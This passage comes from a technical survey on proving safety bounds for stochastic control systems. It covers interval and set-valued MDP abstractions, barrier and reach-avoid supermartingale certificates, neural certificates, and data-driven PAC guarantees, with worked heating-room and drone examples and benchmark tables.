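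Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, propose two ways to keep this information. A multi-interval MDP adds intervals for groups of cells, which may overlap. This removes many of the spurious distributions, but the greedy procedure no longer applies, and one has to solve a linear program for every cell and input at every step. A set-valued MDP does away with intervals. Each slice leads with its exact probability to the group of cells that its reachable set touches, and the adversary only chooses where in the group the system ends up. The worst choice is always the cell with the lowest safety probability, so the inner minimum becomes

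Σ P(c) · min over s' in q(c) of V(k+1)(s'),

where c runs over the slices, P(c) is the probability of a slice, and q(c) is its group of cells. Finding the smallest number in each group is enough.

Their running example has six cells in a row and five slices with probability 0.2 each. The first slice leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on. Suppose the safety probabilities of the six cells are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. In the set-valued model, the worst case is the average of the last five values, which is 0.70, and the best case is 0.80. The IMDP has lower bounds of zero for all cells, and upper bounds of 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others. Its adversary can put 0.2 on cell 6 and 0.4 each on cells 5 and 4, for a worst case of 0.62. The best case is 0.88, so the gap between best and worst case is 0.26, compared with 0.10 in the set-valued model.

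Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and slices, a set-valued MDP is never looser than a multi-interval MDP, whichever groups the latter uses. In their 2026 paper, they show that the set-valued MDP also has vanishing ambiguity, because the adversary can only move the outcome within a group, and the groups shrink along with the cells. For a room with bounded disturbances and cells and slices 0.01 degrees wide, their formula limits the ambiguity diameter to 0.03 degrees.

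The convergence proof assumes a fully known model, finitely many inputs, a closed and bounded safe set, and dynamics that are Lipschitz in both state and disturbance. The disturbance must be bounded, which excludes Gaussian noise. The next state must also have a bounded probability density, so that it is unlikely to land very close to the edge of a region, where V can jump. Many mechanical systems have no such density. If wind acts only on a drone's velocity, for instance, the current position and velocity may fix the next position exactly. An abstraction can still give sound bounds for this drone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge.

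The same paper tests the theory on a heating problem in which a room must come within a quarter of a degree of 21 °C in 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22 °C. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 cells and 256 slices, the bounds of the set-valued model are within 0.02 of each other. Those of the IMDP do not improve with refinement. In a second test, a cart faces the same task as the cleaning robot with the wet wheels, and over much of the floor the IMDP bounds are practically 0 and 1. (This test uses Gaussian noise, which the theorem does not cover.)

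The results of the larger experiments in the 2025 paper are more favorable to IMDPs. The table below gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds and the time to solve the finite model, for a wheeled robot in two and three dimensions and for a building with four rooms.

| System | Cells | Gap, IMDP | Gap, set-valued | Time, IMDP | Time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 dimensions | 901 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.6 min | 0.7 min |
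| Robot, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
| Robot, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

For the two-dimensional robot, the IMDP bounds tighten with refinement, but the gap between them is not guaranteed to close. The set-valued model always has the smaller gap, but in three and four dimensions it takes several times as long to solve because more groups overlap. Multi-interval MDPs were slow, taking 110 minutes for the four rooms and exceeding the six-hour limit for the finer versions of the three-dimensional robot.

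Gracia and Lahijanian also simulated the systems, and the success rates always fell between the bounds, mostly near the upper one. For the three-dimensional robot with the finest slices, the set-valued model guarantees a success probability of 0.71 on average, while 91% of the simulated runs succeeded. Even with a good abstraction, the guaranteed probability can therefore be considerably lower than the controller's actual success rate.

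### The cost of dimension

The number of cells grows with the dimension, as it does for the grids used in the backward recursion. With 100 cells per axis, a six-dimensional system, such as one that describes only a drone's position and velocity, needs 10¹² cells. Storing one eight-byte number per cell takes eight terabytes, and storing the transition probabilities takes far more.

In the heating experiments, this quickly becomes a problem even with coarse cells. With 12 cells per room, two rooms need 144 cells, three need 1,728 and four need 20,736, plus one for the outside in each case. The number of slices also grows, from 17 to 65 to 257, because each room has its own disturbance. The set-valued model takes 0.004 GB for three rooms and 0.544 GB for four. If memory kept growing at this rate, a fifth room would need more than 65 GB, about twice the memory of the computer used in the experiments.

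Simple changes can reduce the memory or computation an abstraction needs. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that a set-valued model needs cells only for the safe set and can treat everything outside as a single state without loosening the bounds. Their convergence theorem also allows cells of different sizes, as long as the largest one keeps shrinking, so a designer can first refine the regions where the gap is widest. AMYTISS, another tool in the competition report, saves memory by recomputing transition probabilities when needed instead of storing them, but this makes the computation longer.

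The structure of the system allows a larger saving. If the disturbances in two rooms are independent, the abstraction doesn't need to store an interval for every combination of their next temperatures. Mathiesen's factored IMDPs use this by keeping separate intervals for separate parts of the state. With 100 cells per room, an ordinary IMDP may need up to 10,000 intervals for each current cell and input, while a factored one needs only 200. In six dimensions with 100 cells each, the numbers are 10¹² and 600.

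Factored models are also tighter. Suppose each of two rooms will be warm at the next step with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and cold otherwise. Each of the four combinations then has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. An ordinary IMDP with these intervals allows the adversary to make both rooms warm with probability 0.36 and both cold with probability 0.32, so they match with probability 0.68. If the rooms are independent, they match with probability at most 0.52, and using a separate interval for each room rules out the higher value. But factoring does not reduce the number of cells, and the recursion must still store a value for each one. For high-dimensional systems, designers therefore often use proofs that need no grid.

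### Tools and their competition

Parallel hardware reduces computing time. In the recursion, the calculation for each cell is independent of the others, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once. Mathiesen also parallelizes the greedy procedure within each cell. He splits it into sorting the next cells by value and adding up how much probability each can still take, both of which have fast parallel algorithms.

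The IntervalMDP.jl paper compares the package with two older programs, PRISM and bmdp-tool, on 35 models from the literature, each with a safety requirement over 200 steps. For the largest model, with tens of millions of transitions, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds, PRISM took 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl took 372 on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card. The graphics card was faster only above roughly 25,000 transitions, because the overhead outweighed the gain on smaller models. The largest model used 4.9 GB of the card's 6 GB of memory, so a slightly larger one would not have fit. Adding one dimension at 100 cells per axis multiplies the number of cells by 100, which more than cancels the 40-fold speed-up over PRISM.

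Tools for stochastic systems are hard to rank. An annual "friendly competition" has compared them since 2018, except in 2024, but many could run only on different benchmarks. For the 2025 edition, Abate and colleagues therefore added simplified problems that more of the tools can handle. The established benchmarks range from a package delivery problem with two continuous variables to seven-variable models of a vehicle and a building, and a chain of integrators with 50 variables. Even two cells per axis would give that chain about 10¹⁵ cells. According to the competition report, some tools can handle only reduced versions of certain benchmarks, so a tool listed in the results for a large benchmark may not have solved the full problem.

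## Certificate functions that bound the risk

A certificate function assigns a number to every state, and the average change of this number in one step gives a bound on the risk. The conditions on the function concern only a single step, so the proof needs neither the backward recursion nor a finite model with transition probabilities between cells. Finding a suitable function is the hard part.

The most common kind is the stochastic barrier certificate. For a given controller and a safe set A, it is a function B that satisfies three conditions, in which x' is the next state and c ≥ 0 is a constant:

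- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x outside A,
- E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + c for every x in A.

The probability that the system leaves A within N steps is then at most B(x(0)) + cN. B must reach at least 1 for the system to leave A, but its expected value starts at B(x(0)) and rises by at most c per step.

### Proof of the bound

The proof uses supermartingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the current value. An example is a gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game. If a supermartingale M is never negative, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches a level λ:

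P(M(k) ≥ λ for some k) ≤ M(0)/λ.

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the fortune reaches λ. On average the gambler still ends up with at most M(0), so the probability that the fortune reaches λ is at most M(0)/λ.

B need not be a supermartingale, since its expected value may grow by up to c per step. The process M(k) = B(x(k)) + c(N − k), held constant from the step when the state first leaves A, is a supermartingale because the term c(N − k) falls by c per step and offsets this growth. If the state leaves A by step N, B is at least 1 at that step, and so is M. By Ville's inequality with λ = 1, the probability that the state leaves A by step N is therefore at most M(0) = B(x(0)) + cN.

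Prajna and colleagues based their 2007 method on an inequality that Ville published in 1939. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the allowance for growth to a 2012 paper by Steinhardt and Tedrake.

### Three certificates for the room

Suppose the room starts at its setpoint and the heater uses the rule u = −0.5x. The next deviation is then 0.5x + w, so the expected deviation halves at each step. The input stays within its limit of 0.5 as long as x is in the safe set. The horizon is 10 steps.

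The simplest candidate is B = x², which is never negative and exceeds 1 outside the safe set. Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.04, where 0.04 is the variance of the disturbance. The expected growth is therefore 0.04 − 0.75x², which is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.04 and the exit risk is at most 0.4. For B = x⁴, the expected growth is 0.0048 + 0.06x² − 0.9375x⁴, which never exceeds 0.00576, so the exit risk is at most about 0.058.

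The true risk is much lower. Because the rule is linear, every future deviation is Gaussian, with a variance that rises from 0.04 at the first step towards 0.053. We can therefore calculate the probability that the deviation exceeds one degree at each step. The sum of these ten probabilities is a union bound on the risk, and it is nearly exact here.

| Method | c | Bound on the exit risk |
|---|---|---|
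| B = x² | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| B = x⁴ | 0.00576 | 0.058 |
| B = exp(8(x² − 1)) | 0.00024 | 0.0027 |
| Sum of Gaussian tails | – | 0.00012 |

The gap comes mostly from the shape of B. Half a degree from the setpoint, x² is 0.25, while the actual chance of failing within ten steps from there is about 0.0003. At that point x⁴ is 0.06 and the exponential function is 0.0025, both closer to the actual risk. If B may also depend on the number of steps left, the exit risk itself satisfies the conditions with c = 0 and gives the exact answer, but a designer who knew the exit risk would not need a certificate.

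The constant c makes the bound looser still, because the bound adds the worst growth anywhere in the safe set at every step. The average of x² levels off at 0.053, but the bound rises by 0.04 per step and reaches 1 after 25 steps. With x⁴, it reaches 1 after 174 steps. Setting c = 0 would stop this growth, but no fixed function then gives a useful bound for this room. Gaussian noise eventually drives the temperature out of the safe set, so B would have to be at least 1 even at the setpoint.

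Synthesis with a loose certificate can also lead to a riskier controller. The rule from the earlier sections, which cancels the whole deviation up to half a degree, has a ten-step risk of about 7 in a million. The risk is nearly twenty times higher under the rule that halves the deviation. With B = x², both rules get the same bound of 0.4, so a search that relied on this function would not favor the safer one.

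### Certificates for reaching a goal

For reach-avoid requirements without a time limit, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a success probability of at least p, one needs a continuous function V and a number ε > 0 such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state,
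- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state,
- E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system reaches the goal is at most 1 − p. The system can't avoid both the goal and the unsafe states forever, because V is nonnegative and can't keep falling by ε per step on average. So the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. If the goal set is empty and ε is zero, V is an ordinary barrier certificate with c = 0, up to scaling.

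Suppose the room's temperature starts half a degree from the setpoint and has to come within a quarter of a degree without leaving the safe set. Under the halving rule, V = 4x² is a valid certificate. It equals 1 at the start and is at least 4 outside the safe set, and outside the goal it falls by at least 0.0275 per step on average. This proves that the success probability is at least 0.75. The true probability is above 0.999. The certificate works even with unbounded noise, because V only has to fall until the temperature reaches the goal.

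### Which conditions are also necessary

Each of these conditions is sufficient, so a function that satisfies it proves the bound. A condition is also necessary, or complete, if every system that meets the requirement has such a function. Cao and colleagues compare several conditions for reach-avoid requirements without a time limit.

| Functions sought | Main restriction | Also necessary? | Convex search? |
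|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate with c = 0, and a second function that falls outside the goal | The system must have some chance of staying safe forever | No | Yes |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | V must cover a region that the system never leaves | No | No |
| Discounted success function | One must choose a discount factor | Yes, for one starting state and a threshold below the true probability | Yes, for a fixed factor |
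| Two coupled functions | One of them must be bounded | Yes, under the same assumptions | Yes |

The first condition doesn't help with reaching a goal in the room, because Gaussian noise rules out staying safe forever. The restriction on reach-avoid supermartingales causes no problem if V covers the whole state space, as 4x² does. A neural network, however, usually covers only a bounded region, and Gaussian noise can push the state out of it. Cao and colleagues suggest treating everything outside that region as unsafe.

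The discounted condition, from a 2024 paper by Xue, requires a function h that is at least p at the start, at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 outside the safe set. Elsewhere, h must satisfy h(x) ≤ λ · E[h(x')], with a factor λ below 1. Without λ, the condition would be unsound for some systems. For example, if a system never moved, h could equal 1 at its starting state even though the system never reached the goal. With λ below 1, this h fails the condition.

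The condition is also necessary. Let T be the number of steps until success, and let h(x) be the average of λ^T over all runs from x, counting failed runs as zero. This function satisfies the condition. As λ approaches 1, its value at the starting state approaches the true success probability, so it exceeds any threshold strictly below that probability once λ is close enough to 1. Different starting states may need different values of λ, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether one value always works for a whole set of starting states.

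If the system is certain to eventually leave the part of the safe set that lies outside the goal, λ = 1 is enough, and the condition is necessary and sufficient. The room is such a system, and its certificate is the success probability itself.

Rules for more complex requirements took longer to develop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes necessary rules as a newer and less explored area than sufficient ones. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) claims to give the first rules that are both sound and complete for all ω-regular requirements. These are the requirements on endless runs that a finite automaton can express, such as "return to the charging station again and again". Completeness means that a suitable function exists, but it may be too complicated to represent with any polynomial or neural network that a computer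 can search for.

One place to look for such functions is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through rewards. It commonly involves estimating a value function, the expected total reward from each state, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal safely, and γ = λ, the value function equals the average of λ^T above.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ω-regular requirements. Suppose a robot under some controller is certain to keep returning to its charging station and receives a reward of 1 for every step there. Away from the station, the value at each state is the discount factor γ times the expected next value, so the value rises on average until the robot returns. Subtracting it from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average,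 as a certificate must. The theorem also assumes an upper limit on the expected time to the next reward, and it covers only controllers that meet the requirement with probability one. The experiments used a finite grid world, where solving a system of equations gives the value function. A trained network only approximates the value function, so one would still have to check the certificate conditions.

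### Polynomial certificates

To search for a polynomial certificate, one fixes the degree and leaves the coefficients open. Every condition then requires some polynomial to be nonnegative, either everywhere or on a given region. This is hard to decide in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares is certainly nonnegative. For the room and B = x⁴, the allowed growth minus the expected growth is

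0.00576 − (0.0048 + 0.06x² − 0.9375x⁴) = 0.9375(x² − 0.032)²,

which proves the growth condition. The condition outside the safe set follows from x⁴ − 1 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x² − 1), since both terms are nonnegative wherever x² ≥ 1. Anyone can check these identities by multiplying out the brackets.

A computer finds such identities by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. For a polynomial of degree 8, the matrix has 15 rows in two dimensions and 1,001 in ten. The dynamics must also be polynomial or be replaced by suitable approximations that bound them. For one two-dimensional system, Cao and colleagues used the discounted condition to prove success probabilities of 0.15 with degree 8, 0.5 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16, each in under 20 seconds. The solver rounds numbers, so a strict proof must also account for rounding errors.

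Synthesis is harder because the unknown controller appears inside the unknown certificate. For example, with u = −ax and B = bx², the expected next value of B contains the product b(1 − a)², and the problem is no longer convex. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) proposes a convex program that finds the controller and certificate together. The certificate has a separate polynomial for each number of remaining steps, and a relaxed version of the backward recursion links these polynomials. The proven bound then subtracts the error allowed at each step, instead of a single worst-case error multiplied by the horizon. However, varying a certificate over time does not make up for a poor shape. In the room example, it lowers the risk bound from a quadratic barrier certificate only from 0.4 to about 0.34.

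Certificates can also cover unknown constants, such as the drone's mass. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each unknown constant as an extra state variable that never changes, so a single polynomial certificate covers its whole range. However, the controllers may depend on the constant, so using one on the drone could require knowing its mass.

### Neural certificates

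A neural network can represent many more shapes than a polynomial of manageable degree, and using one as the certificate does not require polynomial dynamics. Training alone does not prove that the certificate's conditions hold at every state, because it reduces violations only at sampled states. Žikelić and colleagues therefore alternate between a learner and a verifier.

The learner trains one network as the controller and another as V, with penalties for violating the certificate conditions. The verifier then checks V on a grid that has a point within distance τ of every state. At each relevant grid point, the expected value of V must fall by more than τK, where

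K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. This margin covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most τL_V, and it changes V at the next state by at most τL_V · L_f · (L_π + 1). If the check fails at some points, the learner adds them to its training data and tries again, and the verifier uses a finer grid. If V passes, the bound is proven no matter how the training went.

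The learner also penalizes large Lipschitz constants so that the verifier can use a coarser grid. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses the same kind of loop. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the dimension, as in a finite abstraction, but the verifier doesn't have to store transition probabilities or repeat the calculation for every step of the horizon.

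With a time limit of three hours, Žikelić and colleagues proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system with limited inputs, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. The comparison method first learned a certificate for reaching the goal and then calculated the risk of entering the unsafe set. It proved 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the third task.

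Probabilities close to 1 are difficult to certify because V must rise from 1 at the starting states to 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones. If these states are half a degree apart and p is 0.9999, V needs a slope of about 20,000 per degree somewhere, and the margin τK is small enough only on an extremely fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the necessary slope to about 18 by training the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. In one of the paper's calculations, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser along each axis, or at least 3,600 times fewer points in two dimensions.

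Badings and colleagues also calculate smaller Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the worst cases of each layer, which makes the constant larger than necessary. For one small network, they lower it from 10 to 4. Their verifier refines the grid only around points that fail the check, and it stops refining once it finds a point that rules out the candidate as a certificate. In their experiments, they proved success probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

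In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) study continuous-time systems described by stochastic differential equations, so their bounds also cover brief failures between time steps. The expected rate of change of V, which depends on V's first and second derivatives, now has to be negative. They divide the state space into cells, calculate guaranteed limits on V and its expected rate of change in each cell, and train the network directly on the worst possible violations, instead of training first and checking afterwards. Once this training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere.

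The required success probability is 0.95 throughout. The table lists the number of cells and the time the method needed. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard test system whose noise grows with its state.

| System | Dimensions | Task | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Verification | 9,227 | 7 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | Verification | 607 | 14 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Verification | 7,319 | 11 min |
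| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Verification | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Verification | 342,208 | 32 h |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Synthesis | 3,944 | 5 min |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Synthesis | 68,502 | 4 h |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Synthesis | 167,411 | 23 h |

An earlier method was faster on the pendulum but ran out of memory in three dimensions. The newer method took 27 times as long in five dimensions as in four, so it is not feasible in ten.

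Kong and colleagues handle a ten-dimensional system in 94 seconds by checking the conditions only at a million random states. With very high confidence, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. If the sampling is uniform, a box with that share of the volume can span 41% of the range along each of the ten axes. The bound on the success probability holds only if the conditions also hold inside that region, which the method does not prove.

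### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to certificates is that a failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe. The search can also fail because the polynomial's degree is too low, the grid is too coarse, or the training went badly. In one test by Cao and colleagues, the search for a reach-avoid supermartingale with a success probability of 0.8 failed after 153 seconds with two hidden layers of four neurons each. With eight neurons per layer, it succeeded on the same system in 31 seconds. For two other systems, the neural search found no certificate under any of the conditions tried, although polynomial certificates existed.

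Completeness results answer only part of this objection, because they guarantee that a safe system has a certificate of the required type but not that the search will find it. A more direct answer is to search also for evidence that the controller does not meet the required success probability. Cao and colleagues show that reversing the inequalities for the two coupled functions gives an upper bound on the success probability. If this bound is below the required probability, the controller provably fails the requirement. If neither search succeeds, it remains unknown whether the controller meets the requirement.

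Joint training changes the controller along with the certificate until a proof succeeds. Žikelić and colleagues tested this on deliberately undertrained controllers for three tasks. With the controllers fixed, they found no certificates. When they trained controller and certificate together, they proved bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum, which suggests that the method needs a reasonable initial controller. They had proved only 93.3% for the same linear system after longer initial training, so the bound depends on how the search proceeds as well as on the controller's quality.

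Joint training answers the objection well for a designer who can choose the controller, and the tilt-rotor result shows that it can work on a fairly realistic model. It does not help an inspector who has to judge a controller already in use.

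## Guarantees computed from sampled data

Most of the bounds so far have relied on a known equation for the system and a known distribution for the noise. A designer may have neither, only measurements or a simulator. One can still compute a bound from such data, but the data are random too, and an unlucky data set can produce a bound that is too high. The guarantee therefore has two layers:

With confidence 1 − δ over the drawing of the data, the safety probability is at least p.

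As with simulated runs, the confidence level refers to the random draw of the data, while the safety probability refers to the disturbances met in operation. Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

### Confidence is not safety

The simplest case is a finished controller that completes N independent simulation runs without a failure. If its true safety probability were p, this would happen with probability p^N. Setting p^N equal to δ gives a lower bound on the safety probability of δ^(1/N), with confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 0.993. Showing at the same confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million runs without a failure.

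Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of runs, because the number depends on the logarithm of δ. A high confidence level is therefore easy to reach and shows little about how safe the system is. In one experiment with the software tool DARSY, Badings and colleagues proved with 99.9% confidence that a controller succeeds with probability at least 0.055. Calling this a "99.9% guarantee" would confuse the confidence in the bound with the probability of success.

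The 0.999 confidence applies to the data set as a whole rather than to each run, so multiplying it by the safety bound of 0.993 gives a misleading probability of about 0.992 that a run is safe. Suppose a manufacturer uses one data set to certify a controller and installs it in 10,000 rooms. A probability of 0.992 would mean about 80 expected failures. The expected number is at most about 70 if the bound is correct, but if the bound is wrong, it is wrong for every room, however many there are, and the guarantee puts no limit on the number of failures.

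A confidence level of 99.9% (δ = 0.001) means that if the procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be correct. A team that keeps collecting new data sets until the bound looks good enough no longer has this guarantee. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one bound was wrong can be as high as 63%.

### From samples to transition intervals

One can synthesize a controller from data by building an IMDP whose intervals come from samples. DARSY simulates many next states for every cell and every input. Each sample starts from a single point, but the interval has to hold for the whole cell, so the tool needs a Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics. If a sample starts at x and lands at x⁺, then a sample starting at any other point y under the same disturbance would land within L · |x − y| of x⁺. The tool therefore replaces x⁺ with a ball whose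 radius is L times the distance from x to the farthest point of the cell.

It then counts the balls that lie entirely inside a target cell and the balls that at least touch it, and uses the exact binomial distribution to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from these counts. Let δ' be the allowed chance that the interval is wrong. The lower end is the probability at which a count at least as high as the first would occur with chance δ'/2. The upper end is the probability at which a count at least as low as the second would occur with chance δ'/2.

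In the room example, with the cell from 0 to 0.5 degrees and the input −0.25, every sample starts from the middle of the cell. L is 1, so each ball has a radius of 0.25 and is exactly as wide as a target cell. It practically never fits into one, so all the lower bounds are zero, as with the reachable sets in the earlier abstractions. If the two middle cells form one block from −0.5 to 0.5, the ball fits whenever |w| is at most 0.25, which happens in 79% of cases. If 789 of 1,000 balls fit and δ' = 0.00002, the lower end of the interval is about 0.73, while the true probability of landing in the block is at least 0.894 from anywhere in the cell. Inflating the samples into balls accounts for about 0.105 of the difference, and the limited number of samples for about 0.06.

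All intervals must be correct at the same time, so DARSY divides δ evenly among them, giving each a share δ'. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The upper bounds grow only logarithmically as δ' shrinks. If none of 1,000 balls touches a cell, the upper bound for that cell is 0.8% when δ' = 0.001, and 2.5% when δ = 0.001 is divided among 32 million intervals.

If all the intervals hold, the robust recursion over the IMDP gives a valid bound for any controller. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* that the bound applies with the same confidence to a controller chosen using the same data, whereas choosing a controller because it happened to do well in simulation reduces the confidence in its simulated results.

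In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings and colleagues had used different formulas. Their lower bound comes from scenario optimization, a theory of optimization problems whose constraints are random samples. One scales a copy of the target cell until it just contains all the sampled sets that lie inside the cell, and the theory limits the chance that a new sample falls outside the copy. The resulting equation is the Clopper-Pearson equation with the allowed error divided by the number of samples, so it is slightly looser. The upper bound adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the observed share:

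share of sets that touch the cell + √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the allowed error. This margin is the same for rare and common transitions. With 20,000 samples and β at one in a billion, a cell that no sample touches gets an upper bound of 2.3%, against 0.1% from Clopper-Pearson. For safety this matters a great deal, because the transitions that lead to failure should be the rare ones.

### An unknown mass as an adversary

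In that paper, the designer knows the form of the linear equations but not the noise distribution or the exact values of some parameters. In the main example, the drone's mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The method computes the probabilities from noise samples and assumes that an adversary chooses the mass.

The method starts from a nominal drone of 1 kg without noise. Each action of the IMDP has a target set, and the controller picks an input that would take the nominal drone there. The real drone misses because its mass differs. If a step lasts one time unit, the largest push of 5 changes the nominal drone's velocity by 5 (apart from drag), but changes that of the lightest drone by 6.67. For each cell, Badings and colleagues compute a set that contains all such errors, over every mass in the range, every point of the cell and every permitted input. Since the equations are linear, it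 is enough to check the corners of these ranges. The next state then lies in

target set + set of possible errors + noise.

Each noise sample turns this expression into a box. As in DARSY, boxes inside a cell count towards the lower bound, and boxes that touch the cell count towards the upper bound. The adversary can place the next state anywhere in the box and choose again at every step, so the guarantee also covers a drone whose mass changes in flight. For a drone with a fixed mass, the guarantee is sound but more pessimistic than necessary.

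In the experiment, the drone had to reach position 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. The grid had 480 cells, and the computation took about 3 seconds with 20,000 noise samples. Badings and colleagues set the noise to almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass. They called a starting state unsafe if the simulated probability of success was below the guaranteed bound, which does not necessarily mean that the drone crashed. With the robust controller, no starting state was unsafe for masses up to the limits of the mass range and well beyond them. With a baseline controller that treated the mass as exactly 1 kg, 6% of the starting states were unsafe at the limits. In simulations with a mass of 0.75 kg, the drone left the safe set under the baseline controller.

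They repeated the test with a second unknown parameter, a spring coefficient, and found the same pattern. In another example, they controlled the dose of an anesthetic for a modelled patient with three parameters uncertain by 10%. They could guarantee safe concentrations for 20 steps unless one of the patient's three compartments already contained too much of the drug.

The adversary can also represent parts of a system that are too large to model together. A building with five rooms has ten state variables, the temperatures of each room and its radiator. Each room must stay within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C for 15 steps of 20 minutes. The main text gives the uncertainty in the radiators' power as 10%, but the appendix gives it as 20%. Even with two rooms, the smallest abstraction ran out of memory, so Badings and colleagues analyzed each room separately and let an adversary choose the heat it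 receives from its neighbours. This heat is limited because the rooms' temperatures differ by at most 5 degrees as long as all rooms are in the safe range. With this method, computing time grows in proportion to the number of rooms. It ranged from under 6 seconds for 375 cells per room to 8 minutes for 7,000, and the finer grids gave better guarantees.

The limit on the heat exchange no longer holds once one room leaves the safe range, so the bound for each room depends on the others. Adding up the risks of the individual rooms gives a bound for the building. If each room stays safe with probability at least 0.99 while its neighbours do, all five stay safe with probability at least 0.95.

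*Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025), a dissertation from Nijmegen, also studies models whose parameters follow a probability distribution. It uses samples of the parameters to obtain PAC guarantees, which hold with a stated confidence for all but a small fraction of the distribution. Suppose a factory produces drones of varying mass, and an engineer verifies that each of 1,000 randomly chosen drones has a success probability of at least 0.9. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.3% of the factory's drones also meet this threshold. An individual buyer may still get one of the others, whereas the worst-case guarantee covers every drone whose mass is in the assumed range.

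### Learning the whole system from a simulator

The user gives DARSY a simulator, a Lipschitz constant, a bounded region to divide into cells, a requirement and a confidence level. The tool returns a controller and a lower bound on its probability of success. It does not need the system's equations or the noise distribution.

No finite number of samples can rule out a transition, so every cell that no sample reaches still gets a positive upper bound on its probability. With thousands of such cells, the adversary could assign a large part of the probability to the worst of them. To limit this, DARSY draws a small first batch of samples and selects only the cells near where they land. It then uses a second, independent batch to compute the probability intervals for these cells. It counts landing anywhere else as failure and puts a single upper bound on the total probability of doing so.

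The tool can also use two layers of intervals, one for single cells and one for blocks of neighbouring cells, as in the room example. This is a data-driven version of the group intervals that Gracia and Lahijanian introduced for known models. Because the blocks do not overlap, a slightly extended greedy procedure still solves the inner minimization.

The table shows the lower bounds for some of the 13 benchmarks, all with 99.9% confidence. The sample sizes are per cell and input. In each pair, the left number comes from an ordinary IMDP and the right from the two-layer version.

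| Benchmark | Dimensions | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room, reach-avoid | 1 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.251 | 0.000 / 0.738 |
| One room, safety | 1 | 0.021 / 0.246 | 0.302 / 0.696 | 0.548 / 0.800 |
| Mountain car, reach-avoid | 2 | 0.055 / 0.059 | 0.770 / 0.772 | 0.974 / 0.974 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise, reach-avoid | 2 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.146 | 0.622 / 0.743 |
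| Wheeled vehicle, reach-avoid | 3 | 0.356 / 0.367 | 0.918 / 0.918 | 0.991 / 0.991 |
| Four rooms, safety | 4 | 0.617 / 0.633 | 0.958 / 0.959 | 0.995 / 0.995 |

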